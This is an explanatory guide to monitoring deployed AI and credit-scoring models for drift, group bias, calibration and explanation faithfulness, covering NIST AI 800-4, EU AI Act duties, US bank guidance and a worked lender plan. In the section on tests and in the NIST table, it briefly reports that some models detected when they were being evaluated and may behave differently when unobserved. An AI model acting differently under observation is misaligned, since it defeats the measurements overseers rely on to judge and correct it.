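# Monitoring deployed AI systems for bias, explainability and reliability

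## What monitoring is and why released systems need it

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly after an organisation has put it into use. A bank that scores loan applications with a statistical model, or a shop that answers customers through a chatbot, tests the system before release and keeps measuring it afterwards to learn whether it still works, whether it treats groups of people differently, and whether people can trust the reasons given for its outputs. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, shares this work with the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. One firm may be both. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track the product's stability, while the organisations that adopt it monitor safety in use.

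*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it still works as expected. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it more broadly, as any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation.

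### Tests, audits and incident reports

Testing before release takes place under conditions the tester chooses. It gives the deployer baseline figures to compare with later ones, but it cannot replace those later figures. Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input and that no test covers the variety of real use. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

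An audit examines a system, or the way an organisation runs it, at one point in time. The boundary between monitoring and auditing is not fully settled. A participant in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and the workshop report lists the question as open. US bank supervisors divide the two by role. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), internal auditors judge whether a bank's practices for managing its models are rigorous and effective, and generally do not repeat the checks themselves.

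Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing a harm. Rao and colleagues count it as one method of monitoring, though a workshop participant objected that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". It also misses harm that appears only when someone counts all of a system's decisions. A woman refused a loan, for example, cannot tell from her own case that the lender refuses women more often than men.

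### Three things to measure

Reliability is how well a system keeps producing correct and consistent outputs. Measuring it usually requires ground truth, the answers that turned out to be correct, each of which is called a label. If the system outputs probabilities, they should also be calibrated, so that of every 100 patients given a 30 percent chance of disease, about 30 turn out to have it. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

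Bias is measured as a difference between groups on a chosen metric. These are mostly protected groups, people who share a trait, such as sex or race, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. One common metric is the selection-rate ratio, a group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. If a hiring tool passes 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Another metric compares error rates across groups. The two can disagree, so a claim that a system is biased must specify the metric. Fairness drift is a change in the difference between groups over time.

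Explainability concerns the reasons given for an output. Feature attribution, a common form of explanation, describes how much each input contributed to the result. The property to measure is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. If a lender's software lists high debt as the main reason for refusing an application, lowering the debt in that application should change its score. If the score doesn't change, there is good reason to doubt the explanation, even if it sounds sensible.

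### Right and wrong decisions

Most measures of reliability and bias start from a table with four cells. For example, a hypothetical clinic uses a model to flag patients who probably have influenza, based on their symptoms. Laboratory tests later show that 100 of 1,000 patients had influenza.

| | Had influenza | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
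| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model was right about 890 patients, an accuracy of 89 percent, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 90 percent. It is more useful to calculate rates separately for patients who were ill and patients who were not. The model flagged 80 of the 100 ill patients, a true positive rate of 80 percent, and missed the other 20, a false negative rate of 20 percent. It also flagged 90 of the 900 patients who were not ill, a false positive rate of 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged patients who were ill, here 80 of 170, or 47 percent. "Positive" means only that the model detected what it was designed to detect. A lender's model may predict either default or repayment, and that choice determines which errors are called false positives and which false negatives.

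The same table can look quite different when drawn up separately for each group. If 80 of the 100 influenza patients were under 65 and the model caught 70 of them, it caught only 10 of the 20 older patients, a rate of 50 percent compared with 80 percent overall. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average measures can mask a decline in performance for particular groups of patients.

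### Why a tested system fails later

Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for speed, availability and error messages. An AI system can show no problems on any of these while its predictions get worse, because it still returns answers in the correct form. Naveed and colleagues call such cases "silent failures".

Statisticians classify changes in the data by which probabilities change and which stay the same. In the notation used here, x stands for the inputs, y for the correct answer, P(x) and P(y) for how often each occurs, and P(y|x) for the probability of an answer given the inputs.

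**Covariate shift** occurs when P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and then opens a clinic in a district with many more elderly people. For a person of a given age, the same symptoms still indicate the same diseases. But the training data included few elderly patients, so the model may have learned their pattern badly, and it is now used on them every day.

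**Label shift** occurs when P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of influenza, which rises and falls with the seasons. In the invented clinic, suppose the number of influenza patients per 1,000 rises from 100 to 300 in January. The symptoms are the same as before, so the true positive rate stays at 80 percent and the false positive rate at 10 percent. The model now catches 240 patients, misses 60 and wrongly flags 70. Precision rises from 47 to 77 percent, accuracy falls from 89 to 87 percent, and the number of missed patients triples, although neither the model nor the disease has changed. Any probability of influenza that the model learned in the autumn is now too low.

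**Concept drift** occurs when P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy, after which applicants default more often than last year's applicants with the same incomes and debts. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for US national banks from their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes the problem more precisely. At a score of 200, a model might have had 60 good accounts for every bad one when it was built, and only 30 later. If the odds halve at every score, the model still ranks borrowers correctly, but roughly twice as many default as it predicts. If high scores also no longer mean much lower risk than low ones, the model is losing its ability to rank borrowers.

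These shifts are harder to tell apart in data than by definition. Label shift also changes P(y|x), since the same cough is more likely to be influenza in January. Label shift alone would produce a uniform halving of the odds, but the flattening requires some further change. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so the analyst also has to know what causes what. Disease causes symptoms, which makes label shift a natural suspicion in diagnosis, whereas in credit the borrower's circumstances cause the default, which makes covariate shift the more natural one.

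Some failures are easier to understand as events than as patterns in data.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default "reasoning effort" of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that two more changes followed, and that users complained for six weeks before the company had resolved all three on 20 April. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so a customer who checked only the model's version would have seen no change. Fortune (2026) described the first change as made "quietly", but a company spokesperson replied that the list of updates available to users had included it. Anthropic wrote that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, that early complaints looked like normal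 variation, and that neither internal use nor evaluations at first reproduced the problem.

A model can be put to a new use after its release. As an example of a practice that may be unsafe, the OCC described a bank that builds a scoring model for business loans under $250,000 and then applies it to people who ask for $1 million. The model hasn't changed, and its test results still hold for the loans it was built for.

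**People who respond to the system.** The same bulletin describes banks that mailed credit offers to everyone within a range of scores. Borrowers in each part of the range repaid almost exactly as the model predicted, but total losses far exceeded the projection because people with weaker scores accepted much more often than people with stronger ones. The banks' own offers had changed the mix of borrowers. As an invented example, suppose a bank expects losses of 2 percent in the upper half of the range and 6 percent in the lower half, and expects equal numbers to accept from each, so it projects an average loss of 4 percent. If four out of five acceptances come from the lower half, the average loss is 5.2 percent, which is 30 percent above the projection, even though the model's prediction for each half was correct.

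### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

NIST's report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories, none of which is named for bias or explainability. The last column of the table below shows where bias, explainability and reliability fall.

| Category | What it asks | Which concern belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliability, including drift and missing ground truth |
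| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Reliability of the service, such as outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Explainability, as users meet it |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | None directly, though a model that behaves differently under observation would spoil any measurement |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws, standards and guidelines? | Any of the three, where a rule requires it |
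| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Bias, as unequal harm to groups |

Bias falls under large-scale impacts because a workshop participant asked how to check that certain groups do not suffer adverse events disproportionately. It fits awkwardly there, since error rates by group come from the same table as overall error rates, and a team that left bias to whoever studies society-wide effects would probably measure it late or never. Explainability comes up a second time, outside the categories, in a general complaint about the lack of visibility into models, where one participant asked whether there is some way to backtrack if harm arises.

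NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based the report on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. Rao and colleagues thank about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. The text gives total attendance as over 250, but the individual figures of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216. Staff drafted the categories with some help from three language models, participants in the largest workshop criticised the draft, and two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, using notes rather than recordings. The report is good evidence of what informed people find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. Rao and colleagues divide the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions, and they prescribe no methods. For instance, they quote a participant's question, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", but don't recommend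 how often to measure.

### Origins in banking and software

Lenders were doing much of this before anyone called it AI monitoring. Credit scoring models date from the 1940s, and by 1997 the OCC expected banks to produce two kinds of reports on them. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the population used to build the model, and are available almost at once. Back-end reports compare repayment with the model's predictions, and take longer because a borrower's quality may take 18 to 24 months to show. The OCC also expected banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff depart from the score, and recommended keeping a log of events so that an analyst could distinguish a failing model from a change in the bank's strategy.

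The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) extended the discipline to bank models in general. It called for independent review, comparison with other models, and continual comparison of estimates with actual results. It also held that purchased models need checking, even if they have "met the market test", because banks that checked such models often found material errors.

Software engineers came to monitoring separately, through DevOps, a way of working that builds automated tests and monitoring into the development and running of software. They were converging on it by 2008, and it was later extended to machine learning as MLOps. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool had evaluated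 it in live production.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued guidance that continues earlier banking guidance. It calls for checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, and it applies the same principles to models bought from vendors. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies expect each bank to decide through its own governance what controls those systems need.

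## Who must monitor, and what a monitoring plan contains

As of December 2026, most general rules on monitoring AI systems either have not taken effect or are not enforced. The European Union wrote the most detailed duties and then postponed them. US bank supervisors replaced their older guidance with a text they do not enforce. Organisations that monitor their systems today do so mainly to avoid losses and to comply with older laws, such as those against discrimination, which apply whether or not a machine made the decision. The postponed rules still matter because they set out what organisations will have to prove later.

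### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, such as consumer lenders' scoring models. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

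Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must be able to use them to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which address bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency, among other risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

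The deployer's duty is lighter than the provider's and depends heavily on the provider's instructions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the provider where relevant. If the instructions name no monitoring measures, the deployer has little guidance. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

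Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives them at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A monitoring team could well be the first to notice such an incident. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. A malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to a harm listed in the Act, such as a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission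 had not published the final guidance by summer 2026.

The current dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act becomes generally applicable, including Articles 72 and 73 |
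| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 26, start for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules start for systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Sources disagree about the first row. The omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems in certain regulated products. In slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), however, the Commission reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying systems apply, so duties elsewhere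 in the Act have no practical effect until then. The slides described the Commission's proposal, which had a more flexible timetable than the final law, but both postpone the same three sections. The Commission's reading also makes more sense, because Article 72 would otherwise require providers to check their systems against requirements that are not yet in force.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without coming under these rules. This gives organisations a reason to leave an ageing model alone even when monitoring shows that it needs rebuilding. The effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining on new data as a significant change. Existing systems intended for public authorities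 must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The law firm Cooley lists that date for all systems intended for public authorities, but the Act sets it in a paragraph on systems already in use, so new ones probably have to comply from the ordinary date.

The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The template due in September 2027 will be voluntary, which the legislators justified as letting providers fit the plan to their own organisation. If the Commission publishes it at the deadline, providers of stand-alone systems will get it three months before their duties begin, so it would be unwise to wait for it.

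If EU financial law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with that law, and it keeps the logs among the records that the law requires. An institution that is itself the provider may build the Article 72 plan into its existing procedures. This avoids a second set of paperwork, but it also makes the quality of monitoring depend on how closely the financial supervisor looks at AI.

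### Guidance for US banks

In April 2026, three US banking agencies issued guidance, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, that replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. Under the new guidance, how often and how broadly a bank monitors a model depends on the model's type, its materiality and the availability of new data. Materiality combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that a model affects, with the importance of the model's purpose. A bank may need only to list an immaterial model, track its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The agencies mention overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. An overlay is a correction that staff make to a model's output, such as raising every predicted default rate by a fifth during a recession.

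The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that never checks its credit model is therefore still taking a legal risk, though a supervisor would have to object to the violation or the unsafe or unsound practice rather than to a missing procedure. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

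The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask the public about banks' use of AI, including the generative models and agents that the guidance leaves out. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, with its front-end and back-end reports. Those reports are still a sensible way to monitor a scoring model, but a bank can no longer cite the 1997 guidance as the reason for producing them.

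### Other US rules and a voluntary standard

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. In Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to adopt AI faster and gave them a year to put minimum safeguards on high-impact uses, including continued monitoring for poor performance and adverse effects. Caputo proposes that agencies also keep a dossier on every AI system they use in an administrative action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo also argues that some updates amount to changing the rule the system applies, and that an agency should have to follow the procedure for changing a rule before making them.

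The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices largely through its general device rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. They can also ask the FDA to authorise planned changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure how these devices perform in practice.

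State and city rules are narrower or less settled. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some automated hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have made deployers review each system every year for discrimination, but the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. A lender with customers there should check the current statute. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies and puts no duty on organisations that only use their systems.

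An organisation can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and have an outside body certify that it complies. The standard calls for monitoring, internal audits and regular review by management, but it sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap in results between groups. A certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation has a process, but little evidence of how well any particular model works.

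### What goes into a plan

A hypothetical lender can illustrate what a monitoring plan contains. Each month it receives 10,000 applications for consumer loans, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. It approves 60 percent of group A's applications (4,800) and 54 percent of group B's (1,080), for a total of 5,880 loans. It expects 5 percent of these loans, or 294, to default. It bought its scoring model from a provider but sets the cut-off score itself.

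The plan starts with an inventory of the organisation's systems and a risk tier for each. The scoring model affects every applicant, so it belongs in the highest tier, whereas a tool that sorts incoming email might need only a yearly check. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model. The lender would be wrong to copy that exclusion, because moving its numerical cut-off changes who gets a loan, just as changing the model does. The inventory should also list each system's data sources, since two models that rely on the same credit bureau can fail at the same time.

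The plan states each system's intended use by listing the decisions, products and people it covers. This description should be specific enough that a colleague can tell when someone has gone beyond it. For example, if the lender wrote "credit decisions", it could start using its consumer model for business loans without anyone noticing the change, so it should write "new consumer loans to individuals" instead.

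The measures need exact definitions. The lender has to specify what counts as a default and how long after approval it will track defaults, because a borrower who is two months late may still repay. It also has to specify whether "approval" means the model's recommendation or the final decision, which staff may have changed. If the plan doesn't settle these choices, two analysts can report different approval rates from the same data, and a change of analyst can then look like drift.

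The monitoring plan lists a baseline for each measure, with the period and the version of the system that produced it. The lender's baseline selection-rate ratio is 0.90, which is group B's 54 percent divided by group A's 60 percent. If the lender treats 0.90 as normal, its monitoring will detect only changes in the gap, so someone still has to decide whether the original gap of six percentage points was justified.

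How often to measure depends on how fast the data arrive and how much there is. The lender can check every day whether applications are reaching the model with all their fields filled in. But a daily approval rate for group B would be close to useless, because the group sends only about 67 applications a day. With so few, the rate would typically differ from its average by about six percentage points by chance, which is as large as the gap between the groups. Over a month of 2,000 applications, the typical chance variation is about one point.

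The logs should let an analyst reconstruct a decision long after it was made. For every application, the lender needs to keep the inputs, the score, the model's version, that day's cut-off, the reasons the software gave, the final decision, any change by staff, and an identifier that links the application to later repayments. The AI Act's six-month minimum is much too short because many loans default later than that, and a lender that had already deleted its logs would have nothing to compare the defaults with. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. The lender can test this by trying to reconstruct a refusal from last year.

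Keeping these logs for a long time conflicts with privacy, since they hold people's incomes, debts and repayment histories. The plan should therefore set a date for deleting them and name who may read them. Records of group membership need stricter limits than the rest. The lender needs them to calculate its ratio, but staff who decide on loans have no reason to see them. For legally sensitive traits, such as ethnic origin, EU law lets deployers process the data to detect bias only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions.

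One named person should own the plan. IAPP observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart, which doesn't show that anyone is in control. Better evidence is a named reviewer with stated powers, a trigger for intervening, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The owner also needs a deputy, since models can fail while the owner is on holiday.

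Somebody besides the model's owner has to question the owner's work. The US banking agencies call this "effective challenge" and say it requires enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange. A junior analyst who finds that the lender has been counting defaults wrongly may be unable to make the head of lending correct it. The agencies hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart, so a small lender doesn't need a separate department. It could hire an outside statistician twice a year, provided the statistician reports to someone other than the model's owner.

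The plan also sets thresholds, the values at which someone must investigate or act, and names who may stop the system. It is better to settle both before anything goes wrong, because a team that sees a bad result has a strong incentive to dismiss it. Stopping the system is practical only if something can replace it. If loan officers take 20 minutes to review each application by hand, 10,000 applications a month require about 3,300 hours, the work of about 21 full-time staff. A lender without those staff needs another fallback, such as an earlier version of the model or a temporary halt to new loans.

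### What a deployer can see in a bought system

The lender can see all the inputs and outputs of the model it bought, its own decisions and, eventually, who repaid. From this, it can calculate approval rates, default rates and changes in the applicants without the provider's help. But it cannot see why a score changed, or whether people like its own applicants were in the training data. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology as proprietary. They still expect a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual results.

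The provider, by contrast, knows how it built the model but doesn't learn which borrowers defaulted unless its customers report back. Neither side can fully monitor the system alone, so the contract has to specify what information they share. The terms below would give the deployer the main information it lacks.

| What the deployer cannot see | Contract term that supplies it |
|---|---|
| When the system changes | Advance notice of every change, and a version number with each output |
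| What a change will do to its own customers | Time to test the new version, with the old one still available |
| Whether the model suits its population | A description of the training data, and test results for each group |
| Why the outputs have shifted | A technical contact who must answer within a fixed time |
| Faults at other customers | Prompt notice of incidents and known errors |
| Whether the provider's test results hold up | The right to run its own tests or appoint an outside tester |

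The notice of changes should cover settings and built-in instructions as well as the model. A contract requiring notice only of new models would not have covered the Claude Code changes of spring 2026.

The provider will want terms of its own, mainly on access to outcomes. The lender could send it monthly totals of defaults by score band, which reveal much less about individual borrowers than the full records. Both sides also need a deadline for telling each other about incidents, since the 15-day limit in Article 73 can start when the deployer becomes aware of one. The lender should also make sure it can suspend the system without paying a penalty, because the law may require a suspension that would otherwise breach the contract.

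A small deployer, such as a lender, may have to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can still detect some changes from outside. A conventional scoring model should give the same application the same score every time, so the lender can resubmit a fixed set of 500 old applications every week. If any score changes, somebody has altered the model or the way it handles data. This method is less reliable with chatbots, whose answers vary even when nothing has changed. The provider must also permit test queries and keep them out of its records of real applicants, which is worth checking before signing the contract.

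### The lender's plan

The finished plan fits on a page. The lender would keep the exact definitions and the contract in separate documents.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and tier | Bought credit-scoring model and the lender's own cut-off; highest tier |
| Intended use | New consumer loans to individuals; no business loans |
| Measures | Default rate and calibration; approval rate by group and selection-rate ratio; whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour |
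| Baseline | 58.8% approved overall, 60% in group A and 54% in group B; ratio 0.90; 5% of approved loans expected to default |
| Cadence | Missing data daily; fixed test set weekly; approvals by group monthly; defaults monthly, by month of approval; explanations quarterly |
| Logs | Inputs, score, version, cut-off, reasons, decision, changes by staff and repayments, for three years |
| Privacy | Group membership stored apart from the application; two named analysts have access |
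| Owner | Head of credit risk, with a named deputy |
| Independent challenge | Outside statistician twice a year, reporting to the board |
| Thresholds (provisional) | Someone must look if the ratio falls below 0.80 or if defaults exceed 6% of a month's loans |
| Power to stop | Owner or deputy, without asking anyone; the board approves a restart |
| Fallback | Previous version of the model; if that fails too, no new loans |

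If group A's approval rate stays at 60 percent, the ratio reaches the 0.80 threshold only when group B's rate falls to 48 percent. Group B would then be getting 120 fewer approvals a month before anyone has to look. The limit on defaults allows about 59 more bad loans a month than the lender expects. The lender chose both provisional thresholds before it knew how much its figures vary in an ordinary month, so it should expect to replace them.

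## Measuring reliability when the right answers arrive late

When a lender grants a loan, it cannot know whether the borrower will repay. Banks usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The full result for January's loans therefore arrives the following January, by which time the invented lender will have approved about 70,000 more. It needs exact measurements for loans at least a year old and indirect measurements for newer ones.

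An early outcome can sometimes stand in for a late one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of researchers using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. The lender could count how many borrowers miss any of their first three payments, and compare them with earlier borrowers at the same stage of their loans. Such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. For instance, if the lender offers new customers a payment holiday, early missed payments will fall even though borrowers are no more creditworthy.

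### Measures that need outcomes

Suppose a lender approves 5,880 loans in one month and refuses 4,120 applicants. Of the borrowers, 412 default and 5,468 repay. The lender can calculate a default rate of 7.0 percent among approved loans, but not the true and false positive rates of its cut-off, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can therefore fill in only two of the four cells in a table of right and wrong decisions. A clinic that tests every patient for influenza, whatever the model predicts, can fill in all four.

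The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, suppose two defaulters had predicted risks of 12 and 4 percent, and three repayers had 8, 3 and 2 percent. The model ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be the same if the model had predicted half of each risk, even though the lender would have set aside far too little money for losses.

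Calibration measures can detect that error. The simplest is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of defaults divided by the number the model predicted. The lender expected 294 defaults and observed 412, a ratio of 1.40. If borrowers default independently, chance would typically move the count by about 17 in either direction, too little to explain an excess of 118. But defaults are not always independent, since the closure of one large employer can make many borrowers default together.

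A calibration curve shows where the errors lie, which a single ratio cannot do. It plots the observed default rate against the predicted rate for each band of scores, and a well-calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The table below divides the lender's loans into three bands and shows three ways the defaults could be distributed.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Risk up everywhere | Safest band fails | Ranking lost |
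|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,764 | 2% | 35 | 49 | 153 | 88 |
| Medium risk | 2,352 | 5% | 118 | 165 | 118 | 118 |
| High risk | 1,764 | 8% | 141 | 198 | 141 | 88 |
| Total | 5,880 | 5% | 294 | 412 | 412 | 294 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | | | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

If risk has risen everywhere, multiplying each prediction by 1.4 would repair the model. If only the predictions for the safest band are wrong, the same correction would help little. Those borrowers now default at 8.7 percent, more often than borrowers rated high-risk, but the correction would raise their predicted rate only to 2.8 percent. It would also make the correct predictions for the other two bands wrong. In the last column the ratio is a perfect 1.00, but borrowers default at 5 percent whatever their score, so the model is useless for deciding who gets a loan. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) gave the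 same warning about hospital models in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, where they wrote that the ratio is a crude measure that can hide errors in the range of risks where doctors make their decisions.

### Comparing inputs and scores with the baseline

While it waits for defaults, the lender can check whether its current applicants and scores resemble those in the baseline. Credit analysts mostly use the population stability index (PSI) for this. They divide a score or an input into bands and calculate

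PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

where q is a band's share in the baseline, P is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. Suppose the lender's low, medium and high-risk bands held 30, 40 and 30 percent of approved loans at the baseline, and now hold 20, 40 and 40 percent. The low band contributes (0.20 − 0.30) × ln(0.20/0.30), or 0.0405. The medium band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes (0.40 − 0.30) × ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.0288. The index is 0.069.

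By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender would therefore get no alert. But at the default rates predicted for each band, the new mix should produce 329 defaults a month instead of 294. The lender should also run the same calculation on all applications, because the cut-off can hide a decline in the quality of applicants.

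The customary limits have no statistical justification. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the index that chance alone would produce depends on the number of customers and the number of bands, but the limits are the same whatever those numbers are. With three bands and 60 loans, chance would push the index above 0.1 about one month in 20. With 5,880 loans, chance would push it above about 0.001 equally often, so the lender's 0.069 is certainly a real change. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods.

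The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares scores without grouping them into bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of people at or below that score in the baseline with the share now, and takes the largest difference. It then calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large. In big samples, chance rarely produces even small differences, so the test is too sensitive. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 percent, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although hardly any practitioner would care about the change. They suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain to managers. In the lender's case the overlap is 90 percent, meaning that a tenth of the loans have moved to a different band.

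Both methods usually examine one variable at a time, whereas maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. It measures how much more similar records are to others from the same period than to records from the other period, and a large difference suggests that the data has changed. It could detect, for example, that high incomes now tend to come with high debts, even if the separate distributions of income and debt are unchanged. The analyst has to choose the measure of similarity, and a poor choice can make the test miss a change.

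No drift detection method is best in every setting. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several on simulated drift of four sizes. At the smallest size, the PSI detected 40 percent of cases and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 30 percent, but the PSI averaged 1.6 false alarms and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 0.2. At the largest size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 90 percent of cases, typically after two days. Maximum mean discrepancy detected nothing at any size, though it has done very well in other experiments. Before relying on a detector, a team should therefore test it on the team's own past data, with changes of known size added.

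A detected change can also come from the measurement rather than from the customers being measured. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a score that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new credit company enters the market and makes an enquiry on everybody for its advertising, every customer appears riskier, but nobody's ability to repay has changed.

### Harmless drift and invisible harm

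An early study on real data showed that data can drift without much change in a model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that used both the images and the model's outputs picked up the first wave, with some delay, while the model's average AUC hardly moved. Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the detector never found a simulated increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it found one only when the increase reached 40 percent. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 images.

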